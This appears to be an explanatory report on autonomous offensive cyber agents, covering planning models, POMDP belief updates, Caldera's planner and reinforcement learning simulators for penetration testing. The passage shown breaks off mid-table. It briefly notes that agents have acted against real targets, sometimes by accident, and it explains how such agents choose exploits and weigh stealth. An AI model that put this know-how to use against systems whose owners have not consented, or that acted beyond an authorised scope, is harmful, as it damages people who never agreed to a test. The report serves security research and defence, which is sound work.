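# Autonomous offensive cyber agents: how they decide, how they are tested, and their move into real operations

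## What is an autonomous offensive cyber agent?

An autonomous offensive cyber agent is software that chooses and carries out attack steps on a computer network to reach a goal set by a person. The goal might be to copy a certain file or gain administrator control over a company's machines. The software works out which machines to examine, which weakness to try and what to do when an attempt fails, without anyone directing the individual steps. Researchers and security firms developed such agents in closed practice environments to test networks and train defenders. Since late 2025, agents have also acted against real targets, either because an attacker sent them or by accident during a test.

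### Penetration tests, red teams and cyber ranges

Organisations have long paid people to break into their systems. The basic form of this is the penetration test, an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists seven definitions of *penetration testing*. In three, testers work under specific constraints. According to a fourth, tests often involve real attacks on real systems and data, using the same tools as actual attackers.

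A red team plays the attacker in an exercise or test, and a blue team defends. The target is usually wider than a single system. NIST's *red team exercise* entry, for example, describes a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. In adversary emulation, a related practice, testers reproduce the known behaviour of a particular kind of attacker. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, base emulation on intelligence about specific adversaries, and use "red team" for testers who work without such intelligence and try to reach their objective undetected.

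Much of this work takes place in a cyber range, a closed network built for practice or testing, where attacks harm nobody. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US government education programme NICE, describes ranges that combine physical and virtual machines and connect them to a simulated internet with working web pages and email.

Human attackers are slow and scarce. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires the active phase of mandatory red team tests at certain financial firms to last at least 12 weeks. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) reports rising demand for adversarial cyber tests, and its *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more trained red teams and full staffing of the existing ones.

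Human attacks are also hard to repeat. A company that wants to know whether its new intrusion detection software is better than the old needs to test both against the same attack, but a team that has already broken in knows the network, and a new team will make different choices. In *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense*, a 2017 report for a NATO research panel, Lange, Kott and colleagues found that wargames between human attackers and defenders are difficult to reproduce and support few general conclusions.

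Software can replay an attack exactly, but that is not always desirable in training. In *Bounty Hunter*, Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2025) want an automated attacker that varies its path from run to run, because defenders who have practised a scenario will recognise the same attack the second time. The attacker should also be able to reproduce any run exactly when a researcher needs to compare two defences.

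### Observing, deciding and acting

An agent works in a loop. It observes the result of its last action, such as a list of machines that responded or an error message. It then updates its record of the network, chooses the next action and passes it to a tool. The loop runs until the agent reaches its goal, runs out of budget or is stopped by a person.

An agent's decision model chooses what to do, and separate tools carry out the choice. Human testers have used most of these tools, such as network scanners and libraries of known attacks, for many years. Caldera, a widely used platform for adversary emulation, lets researchers replace the decision model and keep the attack actions. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues replaced Caldera's decision model with their own planning method.

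*COHORT* (2026) sorts defensive agents into four groups by how they choose actions, and the same groups apply equally well to offensive agents. A scripted agent follows a fixed sequence of actions. A planning agent keeps a model of the network and uses it to build a sequence of actions. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. An agent based on a large language model (LLM) uses what the model learned from text before it was deployed on the network.

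An LLM by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and the loop. Australia's signals intelligence agency makes a similar distinction between AI systems that generate information for a person to review and "agentic" ones that make decisions, use tools and take actions with limited human intervention (ASD, 2026). According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), scaffold designers increasingly separate a planner, which breaks the goal into tasks, from an executor, which performs them, and a feedback component may then check whether each action worked.

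The survey also argues that the offensive power of these systems comes from the scaffold and not the underlying model, because several systems complete tasks that the bare model refuses when asked directly. That inference is weak because a refusal is evidence of what the developer trained the model to decline, and shows little about what the model can do. A better test would put one model into several scaffolds, and several models into one scaffold. Until someone has done that for a given system, we can only attribute its results to the model and scaffold together.

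### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through similar stages. The attacker first does reconnaissance to learn which machines and services exist, then gains a foothold, often on a machine of little value and with an ordinary user's rights. Next, the attacker seeks wider privileges, such as an administrator's, and moves to machines that are unreachable from outside the network. The last stage is the objective, which may be to copy data, alter it or stop a service. The order is loose because the attacker repeats reconnaissance from each new machine, and a failed attempt may send the attacker back several steps.

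The standard vocabulary for describing cyberattacks comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of observed real-world attacker behaviour maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. A *tactic* is a short-term goal, such as gaining first access. A *technique* is a means to that goal, a *sub-technique* is a more specific version of a technique, and a *procedure* is the way a particular attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique.

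ATT&CK grew out of adversary emulation exercises that MITRE began running in 2010 in a heavily monitored part of its own corporate network. MITRE needed a common set of terms that the attackers could use to write their scenarios and the defenders could use to measure their progress. According to Strom and colleagues, the first version dates from September 2013, and the first public version followed in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks as of October 2026. The newly added campaigns include an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

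Someone building an agent can use the catalogue as a list of action types and to state which of them the agent can perform. The decision model must still choose among them. The catalogue is also incomplete. Strom and colleagues warn that it documents known behaviour and that covering every technique is unrealistic.

Few agents span the whole course of an intrusion. The survey of agentic security assigned each paper it reviewed to the stages that the paper's system supports:

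| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 35 |
| Scanning | 22 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | 52 |
| Exploiting them | 50 |
| Post-exploitation (privileges, movement between machines) | 13 |
| Persistence (keeping access over time) | 2 |
| Exfiltration (copying data out) | 3 |

The survey suggests two reasons for the drop after exploitation: ethical reluctance to build autonomous malware, and the difficulty current models have in staying stealthy and keeping track of a long operation. Immediate feedback also helps in the early stages, since an exploit either works or fails. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues found the opposite gap in many earlier approaches, including Caldera, which begin only after the attacker is inside. So reports that software "hacked a network" by itself may describe quite different achievements, depending on where the software started and stopped.

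### Simulation, emulation and live networks

A simulation computes the effects of actions in an abstract model. An attack on a machine might have a 60 percent chance of success, and the program draws a random number to decide whether it succeeds. This is fast and takes little computing power, so an agent can run through many attacks without touching a real machine. An emulation runs real software on real or virtual machines, where actions take real time and can fail for reasons that no designer wrote into a model.

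Cyber ranges are not always fully separate from live systems. Lange and colleagues report a classification by Davis and Magrath, two Australian defence researchers, that includes a third type of range, the overlay, in which experiments share the hardware of a working production network. The label "cyber range" therefore does not establish how far an agent is from systems that people depend on.

On a live network, the owner's consent distinguishes a security test from an intrusion. With consent, the person in charge sets a scope, which is the set of systems and actions they have authorised. An out-of-scope action is one that targets any other system or person, or is of a kind they did not authorise. Most of what an agent observes does not show whether the owner has consented. A scan, for example, returns the same list of machines with or without a signed contract. The limits therefore have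 to come from outside the loop, as instructions to the agent or technical barriers around it.

The three settings differ in how firmly those limits hold. A simulation includes nothing of the outside world unless the designer models it. In an emulation, the limits depend on how well the range is isolated from everything else. On a live network, the agent may be one connection away from systems that belong to other people.

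### Degrees of autonomy

Attack software ranges in autonomy from a script that runs the same steps in the same order every time to an agent that is given only a goal. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) proposes six levels, from manual work to full autonomy, modelled on those that car makers use for driving automation. Its examples include Metasploit, a long-established penetration testing framework, and several research systems that rely on language models.

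| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person does everything by hand | Impossible in practice |
| 1 | Manual tools | Tools run commands; a person makes every decision | Metasploit |
| 2 | LLM-assisted | A model suggests a strategy and writes code; a person carries out the actions | PentestGPT |
| 3 | Semi-automated | Software runs whole attack sequences in well-defined scenarios; a person handles unusual cases and checks results | AutoPT, VulnBot |
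| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | Software plans, scans, exploits and suggests repairs; a person oversees it | CAI |
| 5 | Autonomous | Software handles all tasks in all conditions | None as of June 2025 |

An autonomous tool chooses its own actions, while a merely automated one follows fixed rules. Mayoral-Vilches compares a traditional website scanner with an AI agent. The scanner visits every page it can find and flags whatever matches its list of known flaws. The agent decides which parts of the site look promising, writes its own tests for them and interprets the results. Both can run all night without a person, but the scanner misses flaws that its programmer did not foresee, whereas the agent can guess at them and test its guesses. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) makes the same distinction for security tools in general: older automation runs predefined workflows and adapts only when people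 update its rules, while agents revise their actions as results come in.

People disagree about how much human involvement an "autonomous" system can have. The company XBOW described its testing system as fully autonomous after the system topped a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform that rewards people for reporting software flaws. But XBOW's staff had reviewed the system's roughly 1,060 findings before submission. For Mayoral-Vilches, a person who can veto the result at any point is part of the system, which rules out level 5. This seems too strict for this report. The review came after the attack steps, and XBOW attributed it to HackerOne's policy on automated tools. It is relevant to how much to trust the findings, but much less to who was choosing the attacks.

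The scale has another drawback for offensive agents in particular. What level 4 adds to level 3 is largely repair, which is of no use to an intruder. An agent that broke into networks for weeks without supervision, and never fixed anything, would fit awkwardly on it. (Mayoral-Vilches also leads the work on CAI, the only example at level 4.)

The survey of agentic security uses four levels of autonomy, from 0 to 3, and its top level requires only that a system plan and execute a whole task with little or no human intervention. It places 39 of 47 offensive systems at that level, including VulnBot, which Mayoral-Vilches calls semi-automated. The two classifications do not really conflict, because the scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that a scale of autonomy may be based on how the agent performs its task, on the agent's role towards the user, or on the role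 left to the user. It is usually more informative to ask who approves each step and how far the software can depart from a plan that someone wrote in advance.

Even a precise label leaves open how these agents decide what to do next, what success in a simulation or cyber range proves about their abilities, and what changes when the target is real and a wrong choice can harm people who never agreed to a test.

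## How does an agent plan an attack from a model of the network?

A planning agent's model describes the machines on a network, the connections between them and the actions an attacker could take. Researchers have mainly used four kinds of model: classical planning, attack graphs, Markov decision processes (MDPs) and partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). They differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows. Models that assume less knowledge are more realistic but harder to solve.

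### Classical planning

In classical planning, each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which become true afterwards. *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026) gives the standard definition of a planning problem as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, S_G⟩. S is the set of possible states and A is the set of actions. The function γ gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state s₀ to one of the goal states in S_G.

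An attack action might require that the attacker controls machine 1, that machine 1 can connect to machine 2, and that machine 2 runs a vulnerable version of some program. Its effect is that the attacker also controls machine 2. Researchers usually write such actions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and give them to a general-purpose planning program.

Core Security, a company that sells penetration testing software, has used this method commercially since 2010. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) describes the company's model. Hoffmann advised the company, which uses a variant of Hoffmann's planner. Each action in the model is a known exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The planner uses each exploit's running time and how often it has worked on similar machines to look for a fast, reliable route from the internet to one or more target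 machines. Security teams mostly use the result to decide where to look for problems.

In this model, the attacker knows the layout of the network and the configuration of every machine, and neither changes during the attack. The attacker keeps any access it gains, and every action is a hop from one machine to another. Under these assumptions, the best plan for reaching a single target is the shortest path through a graph, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds quickly. If actions can have several preconditions that depend on earlier steps, such as access to one machine and a password from another, finding some plan is still easy. Finding the best one is NP-complete, as Hoffmann notes in the slides for the paper, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

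The least realistic assumption is that the attacker knows every configuration. Even a network's owner cannot track every program that employees install and update. Core Security's tool therefore scans the whole network first, then plans as if the most plausible configuration were certain. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*, object that these scans take time, generate heavy traffic and still leave some uncertainty. However, Hoffmann had heard that customers liked the simple model so much that Core Security was reluctant to pay for a better one.

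### Attack graphs

Security researchers began to develop attack graphs in the late 1990s. These graphs describe actions much as planners do. A planner typically returns one plan, whereas an attack graph shows a human analyst all the routes an attacker could take, or at least the most important ones.

According to Hoffmann, the term "attack graph" has had several meanings. In some early work it referred to the descriptions of the actions, and later to the full set of states that an attack could pass through. Each additional yes-or-no fact about the network doubles the number of states, so 30 facts produce about a billion. In the early 2000s, researchers including Ammann and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that an attacker never loses anything already gained. A program can then start with the facts that are initially true and repeatedly add whatever becomes reachable until nothing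 new appears, which takes at most 30 rounds for 30 facts.

Listing every route still takes a lot of computation, because the number of routes can grow exponentially even when it is easy to work out which machines are reachable. In *HARMer*, Enoch, Huang and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem by splitting the graph into two layers. The upper layer records which machines can reach each other, and the lower layer records each machine's weaknesses. They also point out that an attack graph does not show which route an attacker would choose, so their system adds rules for choosing one based on security metrics. They tested it on a real company network and on Amazon's cloud service.

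An attack graph becomes a decision model only when someone adds a rule for choosing. It also cannot prove that a network is secure. Hoffmann notes that these models describe potential weaknesses at a high level and do not reproduce the network exactly, so a real attack may exist even if the graph contains none.

### Markov decision processes

In classical planning and attack graphs, an action works whenever its preconditions hold, but in a Markov decision process (MDP) it may still fail. An MDP consists of states, actions, an initial state and a function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each step also has a reward or a cost. The solution is a policy, which specifies what to do in each state the attack might reach, including after a failure.

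Hoffmann shows how to turn Core Security's model into an MDP by replacing the preconditions about the target's configuration with a single probability of success, such as 0.3. Core Security already had suitable numbers because it recorded how often each exploit worked on machines that looked similar in a scan.

Attack planners that account for each exploit's probability of success can be fast. In the doctoral thesis *Automated Attack Planning*, Sarraute (2013) built one that assumes each exploit succeeds or fails independently of the others. Its running time grows as M² · n log n, where M is the number of machines and n is the number of actions, and it handled networks of up to 1,000 machines.

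The weakness of this approach is that the probabilities never change during the attack. Suppose an exploit has a 30 percent chance of success and the agent tries it ten times. In the MDP, the chance that at least one attempt works is 97 percent. But an exploit usually fails because the target lacks the flaw, and in that case the tenth attempt will fail like the first. Hoffmann prevents this repetition by allowing each exploit only once per target, but the agent still learns nothing from a failure. If two exploits depend on the same setting, the failure of one should lower the estimated chance that the other will work, but this MDP leaves that estimate unchanged.

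### POMDPs

A POMDP deals with this by treating the state of the network as unknown. It is usually defined as a tuple ⟨S, A, Ω, T, O, r, b₀⟩:

- S is the set of possible states, such as every combination of software on the machines and access held by the attacker.
- A is the set of actions, which now includes scans as well as exploits.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as "attempt failed".
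- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.
- r is the reward or cost of each step.
- b₀ is the initial belief, which assigns a probability to every state.

After taking action a and observing o, the agent updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

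The sum gives the probability that the network is now in state s′, before the agent takes the observation into account. The agent multiplies this probability by how likely the observation would be in that state, then divides by the overall probability of the observation so that its beliefs add up to 1.

A failed exploit can give an agent information about a machine's configuration, as a scan does. *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2013) gives the example of a machine with eight equally likely configurations. A scan of the operating system rules out four of them, leaving four with probability 1/4 each. If the agent instead tries an exploit that works on only one configuration and the exploit fails, seven remain, each with probability 1/7.

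In this model, exploits and scans are deterministic, so the same action on the same configuration always has the same result. The agent is uncertain only about which configuration the machine has. There is therefore no point in repeating an exploit, but the result of one exploit can help the agent predict whether another will work. In a second example, two exploits both fail if the target has a certain protection switched on. Success earns a reward of 100, and each attempt carries a penalty of 10. At first the second exploit has about a 20 percent chance of working, so trying it has an expected reward of about 10. After the first exploit fails, the protection is probably on, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the agent does better to give up.

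Sarraute and colleagues derive the agent's initial belief from the results of the last penetration test, which they assume to be perfect, and an estimate of which programs users have updated since then. This makes sense for a company that tests its own network every month. An outside attacker has no such report, and Hoffmann calls the question of how to obtain the initial belief "still wide open".

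### When is a scan worth its cost?

The following POMDP is small enough to solve by hand. A machine is vulnerable with probability 0.4. If it is vulnerable, an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time, and success earns a reward of 100. A scan subtracts 5 from the total reward. It comes back positive for 90 percent of vulnerable machines and 10 percent of the others. The agent may scan at most once and attack at most once.

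Suppose first that an attempt carries a penalty of 10. An immediate attack succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so its expected value is 36 − 10 = 26.

If the agent scans first, the probability of a positive result is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. By Bayes' rule, a positive result raises the probability that the machine is vulnerable from 0.4 to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. An attack would then bring in about 77 on average, for a net value of 77 − 10 = 67. After a negative result, the probability falls to about 0.07 and an attack would bring in only about 6 on average, which is less than the 10 subtracted for attacking, so the agent gives up. Scanning first is therefore worth 0.42 × 67 − 5, or about 23.2, which is less than attacking at once is worth, so the agent should attack without scanning.

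If an attempt costs 30, the order reverses:

| Cost of an attempt | Attack at once | Scan first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 23.2 | Attack |
| 14.8 | 21.2 | 21.2 | Equal |
| 30 | 6 | 14.8 | Scan |
| 40 | −4 | 10.6 | Scan |

The scan saves the cost of an attempt 58 percent of the time, but it costs 5 and sometimes misses a vulnerable machine. Together, the scan's cost and the expected loss from missed machines come to 8.6, so scanning first and attempting the attack directly are equally good when an attempt costs 8.6 / 0.58, or about 14.8.

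Each of the simpler models would lead an agent to the worse choice in one of these cases. An agent that always scans before it plans, as Core Security's tool does, would earn 23.2 instead of 26 when the penalty for an attempt is small. Hoffmann's MDP has no scans, so an agent using it would attack at once and earn 6 instead of 14.8 when the penalty is 30. The POMDP agent compares scanning first with attacking at once and picks the better option.

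A planner can weigh an attempt's risk of detection as well as the time it takes. Sarraute and colleagues add a penalty for this risk, and a person has to decide how large it should be. Two agents with the same tools and beliefs may therefore act quite differently on the same network if one designer cared more about stealth.

### Why Sarraute and colleagues split the network

POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), they are PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is limited, which makes them at least as hard as NP-complete problems. Without a limit, they are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case.

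Networks make this worse because the number of states multiplies with each machine. If a machine can have |C| configurations, a network of |M| machines has on the order of |C|^|M| states. In the example with two exploits and one protection, Sarraute and colleagues needed 20 states for a single machine, so ten such machines would need trillions. Their first experiments used only three states per machine, but the solver still ran out of memory at eight machines.

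Their solution was to use POMDPs only for individual machines and to combine the results. It relies on the fact that most networks consist of clusters of machines with firewalls between them. The method has four levels:

1. Divide the network at its choke points. If every route to some area passes through one cluster, calculate the value of that area separately and add it to the reward for breaking into the cluster.
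2. Where several routes exist, evaluate them one at a time and count each reward only once.
3. Within a cluster, choose which machine to attack first. Once the attacker controls it, the firewall no longer protects the others.
4. Solve a small POMDP for each machine, and reuse the answer when the same problem comes up again.

Dividing the network at choke points causes no loss of accuracy, and the other simplifications can make the method underestimate an attack's value but never overestimate it. Sarraute and colleagues compared the method with a single POMDP for the whole network, using Core Security's test scenario. The method's attacks were worth 1.96 percent less on average and 14.1 percent less in the worst case. With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, it always finished in under 37 seconds.

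These good results come from networks of different sizes. The researchers could measure the loss only on networks of up to six machines, where the full POMDP was solvable. The average loss rose with each added machine, reaching 4.37 percent at six, and is unknown at 100. They also did not compare the method with Core Security's existing approach of scanning everything and then planning. In 2019, *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* still described it as uncertain whether POMDPs performed better than classical planning.

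### Hoffmann's taxonomy

Hoffmann compares the models by what the attacker is uncertain about (nothing, the outcomes of actions, or the state of the network) and by how actions can interact. In the simplest models, each action is a hop between two machines. In *monotonic* models, an action can depend on several things the attacker has gained, such as passwords, but the attacker never loses any of them. General models drop the rule that nothing is lost, so a failed exploit might crash the target.

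Hoffmann places existing work in this grid, including a 2005 model of insider attacks by Boddy and colleagues and a 2014 model by Durkota and Lisý:

| Uncertainty about | Hops between machines | Monotonic actions | General actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Core Security's model | Attack graphs | Boddy and colleagues |
| Outcomes of actions | Core Security's model as an MDP | Durkota and Lisý | No example |
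| State of the network | Core Security's model as a POMDP | No example | Sarraute and colleagues |

The table shows that attack graphs are no more realistic than classical planning about what the attacker knows. Many allow richer actions than Core Security's model, but they still assume full knowledge of the network. The table also shows that a model can include uncertainty without making the actions more complicated. Hoffmann thought the most promising models were the new combinations this produces, which might be realistic enough to be useful and simple enough to solve.

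The grid leaves out planning that allows for several possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing* (Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues, 2017) later proposed something similar, in which a plan branches according to what the attacker observes. The grid also leaves out a defender who reacts. Hoffmann did this to deal with simpler problems first, and argued that an intrusion is basically over once the defender notices it. That seems doubtful for a large network, where defenders may find one compromised machine and miss the others.

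### The Caldera planner

MITRE's Caldera platform began with a planner that combined classical planning, MDPs and Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an answer from many random trials. *Intelligent, Automated Red Team Emulation* (Applebaum, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes the planner.

The planner's model was a *logical encoding*, a set of facts and rules about machines and user accounts. Many facts came in pairs. For instance, one fact recorded that two machines were connected, and another recorded that the attacker knew about the connection. The planner also used adversary profiles. *CALDERA* (Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis, 2022) defines a profile as the set of actions available in an operation, so a user can imitate different attackers by changing the profile.

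Miller, Alford and colleagues, in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, explain how the planner chose its next action. Since it had only a partial view of the network, it filled in the rest with guesses to create a complete, fictional network that agreed with everything it had observed. For each type of action, it then found the shortest plans that ended in that action. It scored each plan by adding up the rewards of its actions, after dividing the reward of the first action by 1, the second by 2, and so on:

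S(p) = R(a₁)/1 + R(a₂)/2 + … + R(aₙ)/n

A plan with rewards of 2 and then 10 scores 2 + 5 = 7, because the second reward is halved. A plan with rewards of 4 and then 4 scores 4 + 2 = 6. The planner would choose the first plan, even though its opening action is worth less. It gave one vote to the first action of the best plan and repeated this with many fictional networks. It then carried out the action with the most votes, observed the result and started again.

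The team tested the planner in a simulation in which a separate program held the true network and revealed only what each action would uncover. The planner did better than both a strategy that went through actions in a fixed order and a greedy one that did not plan ahead. These are fairly weak baselines, and the simulated network followed the same rules as the planner's own model.

Applebaum and colleagues also reported that people were using their tool, Caldera, to find vulnerabilities and train blue teams. This is not evidence for the planner they had tested, which, according to Miller and colleagues, was too slow for Caldera's real data model, with its 15 main types of object instead of two. A variant that guessed only a few missing facts at a time performed much better in the simulation, but was still too demanding. Caldera had followed a hard-coded procedure until the team gave it a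 simpler planner, which tries all sequences of actions up to a fixed length. If an action would discover a new machine, this planner adds a placeholder for the machine and continues planning. The team had not tested it rigorously, but reported that it could take over entire laboratory networks.

### Can an attacker plan for the unknown?

Miller and colleagues argue from this experience that real attackers face "unbounded uncertainty", because they cannot list the possible results of some actions before trying them.

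An exploit either works or fails, so a planner can prepare for both. But the login details an attacker collects from a machine might belong to any number of accounts, including ones the attacker has never heard of. A planner could include a general outcome such as "finds some new accounts", but it could not work out in advance which machines those accounts could access. Formally, the attacker at time i is aware of only a subset Fᵢ of the propositions P that describe the network, and does not know what the rest of P contains. The authors conclude that no one can write a complete plan beforehand, so the agent has to choose the best next action, observe what happens and plan again.

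A POMDP policy responds to observations instead of following a fixed script, but Sarraute and colleagues assume finite lists of states and observations, and an attacker who knows which machines exist. These assumptions suit a company testing its own network, but not MITRE, which wanted a tool that users could run without first describing their network. The two groups disagree partly because they were solving different problems.

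The argument is also stronger against offline methods of solving POMDPs than against online ones. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* explains that offline methods work out the best action for every possible situation in advance, while online methods search for a good action in the current situation. An online planner alternates between planning and acting, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

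The planner would still need some way to represent accounts and machines that it has not discovered. A program that can generate plausible networks would be enough, since the planner could sample from it instead of needing a complete list. MITRE's original planner did roughly this when it invented networks and took a vote across them, and it beat the greedy strategy. Miller and colleagues gave up this approach because the guesses were slow to produce and became less accurate as the planner had to guess more. These are serious practical problems, but they do not show that planning under such uncertainty is impossible.

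The argument is therefore best understood as engineering advice that an agent in an unfamiliar network should plan a short way ahead and revise its plan after every observation. This gives up any guarantee that its choices are optimal, but a POMDP solver guarantees optimal choices only if its model is correct, which it may not be. No one has yet compared the two approaches on the same networks, so it is unclear how much the solver's extra reasoning about probabilities helps in practice.

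Caldera later moved away from planning because, Alford and colleagues report, developers added new actions faster than anyone could write the preconditions and effects that a planner needs. By 2022 the platform had nearly a thousand actions. Its built-in planners either worked through them in a fixed order of priority or sorted them into stages. Alford and colleagues warn that an agent using such simple strategies is easy to fool with fake servers and passwords, since it will keep trying each one.

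*A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes writing these definitions by hand as labour-intensive, and *CVE2AP* (2026) finds that most planning systems still depend on it. *CVE2AP* instead uses language models to write the definitions from published descriptions of vulnerabilities. Another approach replaces planning with reinforcement learning.

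## How does an agent learn to attack by trial and error?

An agent can also learn to attack through reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a planner with a description of what each action requires and achieves. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer actions that lead to a high total reward. It starts out acting almost at random and may need millions of attempts, so nearly all training takes place in simulations. Someone still has to describe how attacks behave, but in the simulator instead of the planner.

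### Turning an attack into a learning problem

Jonathon Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati set out a common formulation as an MDP in *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning*. The action list contains every scan and exploit, once for each machine, and the reward is the value of any newly captured machine minus the cost of the action. The agent trains over many *episodes*, each a complete attack. An episode ends when the agent has captured the target machines or used up its steps, and the simulator then resets the network.

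As in a POMDP, the network's true state is hidden and the agent receives only observations, such as a list of services (programs that accept network connections) from a scan. Schwartz and Kurniawati simplified the problem by treating everything the attacker has found out so far as the state. Each service on each machine is then recorded as present, absent or unknown. With 16 machines and 5 services, these records alone allow 3⁸⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁸, so an agent will see only a tiny fraction of them.

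### The Q-learning update

Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The score estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and then continues as well as it can. After every action, the agent corrects the score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest score of any action available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far the score moves towards the new estimate.

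Suppose an agent scans a machine for the first time. The scan's score is 0, and its cost gives a reward of −1. The scan reveals a weak service, and an exploit against that service already has a score of 10 from earlier episodes. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the new score is:

0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0) = 0.5 × 8 = 4

The scan's score has risen to 4 even though the scan captured nothing and its immediate reward was negative. If the same thing happens again, the score rises to 6, then 7, and approaches 8. In this way, the value of capturing a machine spreads back to the steps that made it possible.

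An agent that always took the action with the highest score might never discover a better one. Schwartz and Kurniawati's most successful table-based agent therefore began by choosing entirely at random and gradually reduced the share of random choices to about 5 percent. A table can hold the scores for a small computer network. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can also estimate scores for states the agent has never visited.

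### Policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly. A neural network takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each action. The agent plays many episodes, and the training program compares the total reward that follows each action with what the agent usually gets from the same position. If the agent usually gets 20, and scanning led to 30 while an immediate exploit led to 12, the program makes the scan more likely and the exploit less likely.

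A few lucky episodes could lead the agent to favour poor actions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual choice for penetration testing agents, reduces this risk by limiting how much the agent's action probabilities can change in one update.

### NASim, CyberBattleSim and CybORG

Real software is too slow for most of this training. Schwartz and Kurniawati measured about four scans per second in attacks between two virtual machines. At that rate, a million actions would take nearly three days. Their simulator, NASim, ran about 17,000 to 126,000 actions per second, depending on the size of the network.

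NASim represents a network as groups of machines with firewalls between them. Each exploit targets one service and succeeds with a fixed probability. NASim leaves out routers and the details of individual connections, and nobody defends the network. In the original experiments, the agent started with a map of the network.

CyberBattleSim, a simulator Microsoft released in 2021, begins after the attacker has taken over one machine. The agent spreads from there, for instance by reusing passwords it has found. In *The Road Towards Autonomous Cybersecurity Agents*, Drašar, Ruman and colleagues compared four simulators and found that CyberBattleSim leaves out the data stored on machines and cannot change the network's layout during an attack.

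CybORG is more detailed. It models files, running programs and user accounts, and it includes defenders and simulated users as well as attackers. But the users are very simple, and the agents take turns, while real attackers and defenders act at the same time. CybORG is best known from the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions for defensive agents. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that one of these competitions limited the attacker to three fixed strategies: one attacker knows the network in advance, one explores it section by section, and one does nothing. A good score in that competition is therefore no evidence of how a defensive agent would perform against an attacker that learns.

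Drašar and colleagues rated CybORG and their own simulator, CYST, as the most suitable for developing agents that could work outside a simulation, but concluded that both still had to be extended considerably. Other environments, such as CyGIL, avoid some of the simulators' simplifications by training agents on emulated networks.

### Early results

Schwartz and Kurniawati believed they were the first to apply reinforcement learning to automated penetration testing. They tested two table-based forms of Q-learning and one form of deep Q-learning on three networks of 16 machines. Each agent trained for two minutes on a laptop and had to capture two sensitive machines.

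All three methods found attacks close to the best possible, and deep Q-learning succeeded in every test run. But success alone was a weak test, because an agent acting at random also captured both machines in 40, 53 and 97 percent of runs on the three networks. The difference was clearer in the rewards. On the standard network, the deep Q-learning agent's best total was 16, while the random agent's was −98 because it wasted so many actions.

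The researchers then varied the network from 3 to 43 machines. All three methods worked well up to 18 machines. Beyond that, deep Q-learning and one table-based method got worse quickly, while the other table-based method continued to work well up to 33. At 43 machines, both table-based methods did worse than acting at random. When the researchers increased the number of exploits to as many as 51 on an 18-machine network, the better table-based method remained nearly optimal, but deep Q-learning did little better than chance.

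These figures come from two minutes of training on a laptop, and longer training would probably have extended the limits. The agents were also tested on the same networks they trained on, so the results do not show whether they learned to attack networks in general or only those ones.

### Does an agent need a memory?

An attacker on a real network sees only the result of its latest action, so it has to remember what it found earlier. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) tested several ways of doing this. They changed NASim to generate a new network of 5 to 8 machines for every episode. The agent had 96 possible actions and had to gain full control of two sensitive machines. Each scan reduced its reward by 1, each exploit reduced it by 3, and each sensitive machine it took over added 100.

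The researchers compared plain PPO with four variants. They tuned each method in 250 trials and then trained it five times, for 5 million steps each time.

| Method | What the agent can use | Steps until learning levelled off | What it learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | The latest observation | 4 million | Mixed all types of action and needed many more steps |
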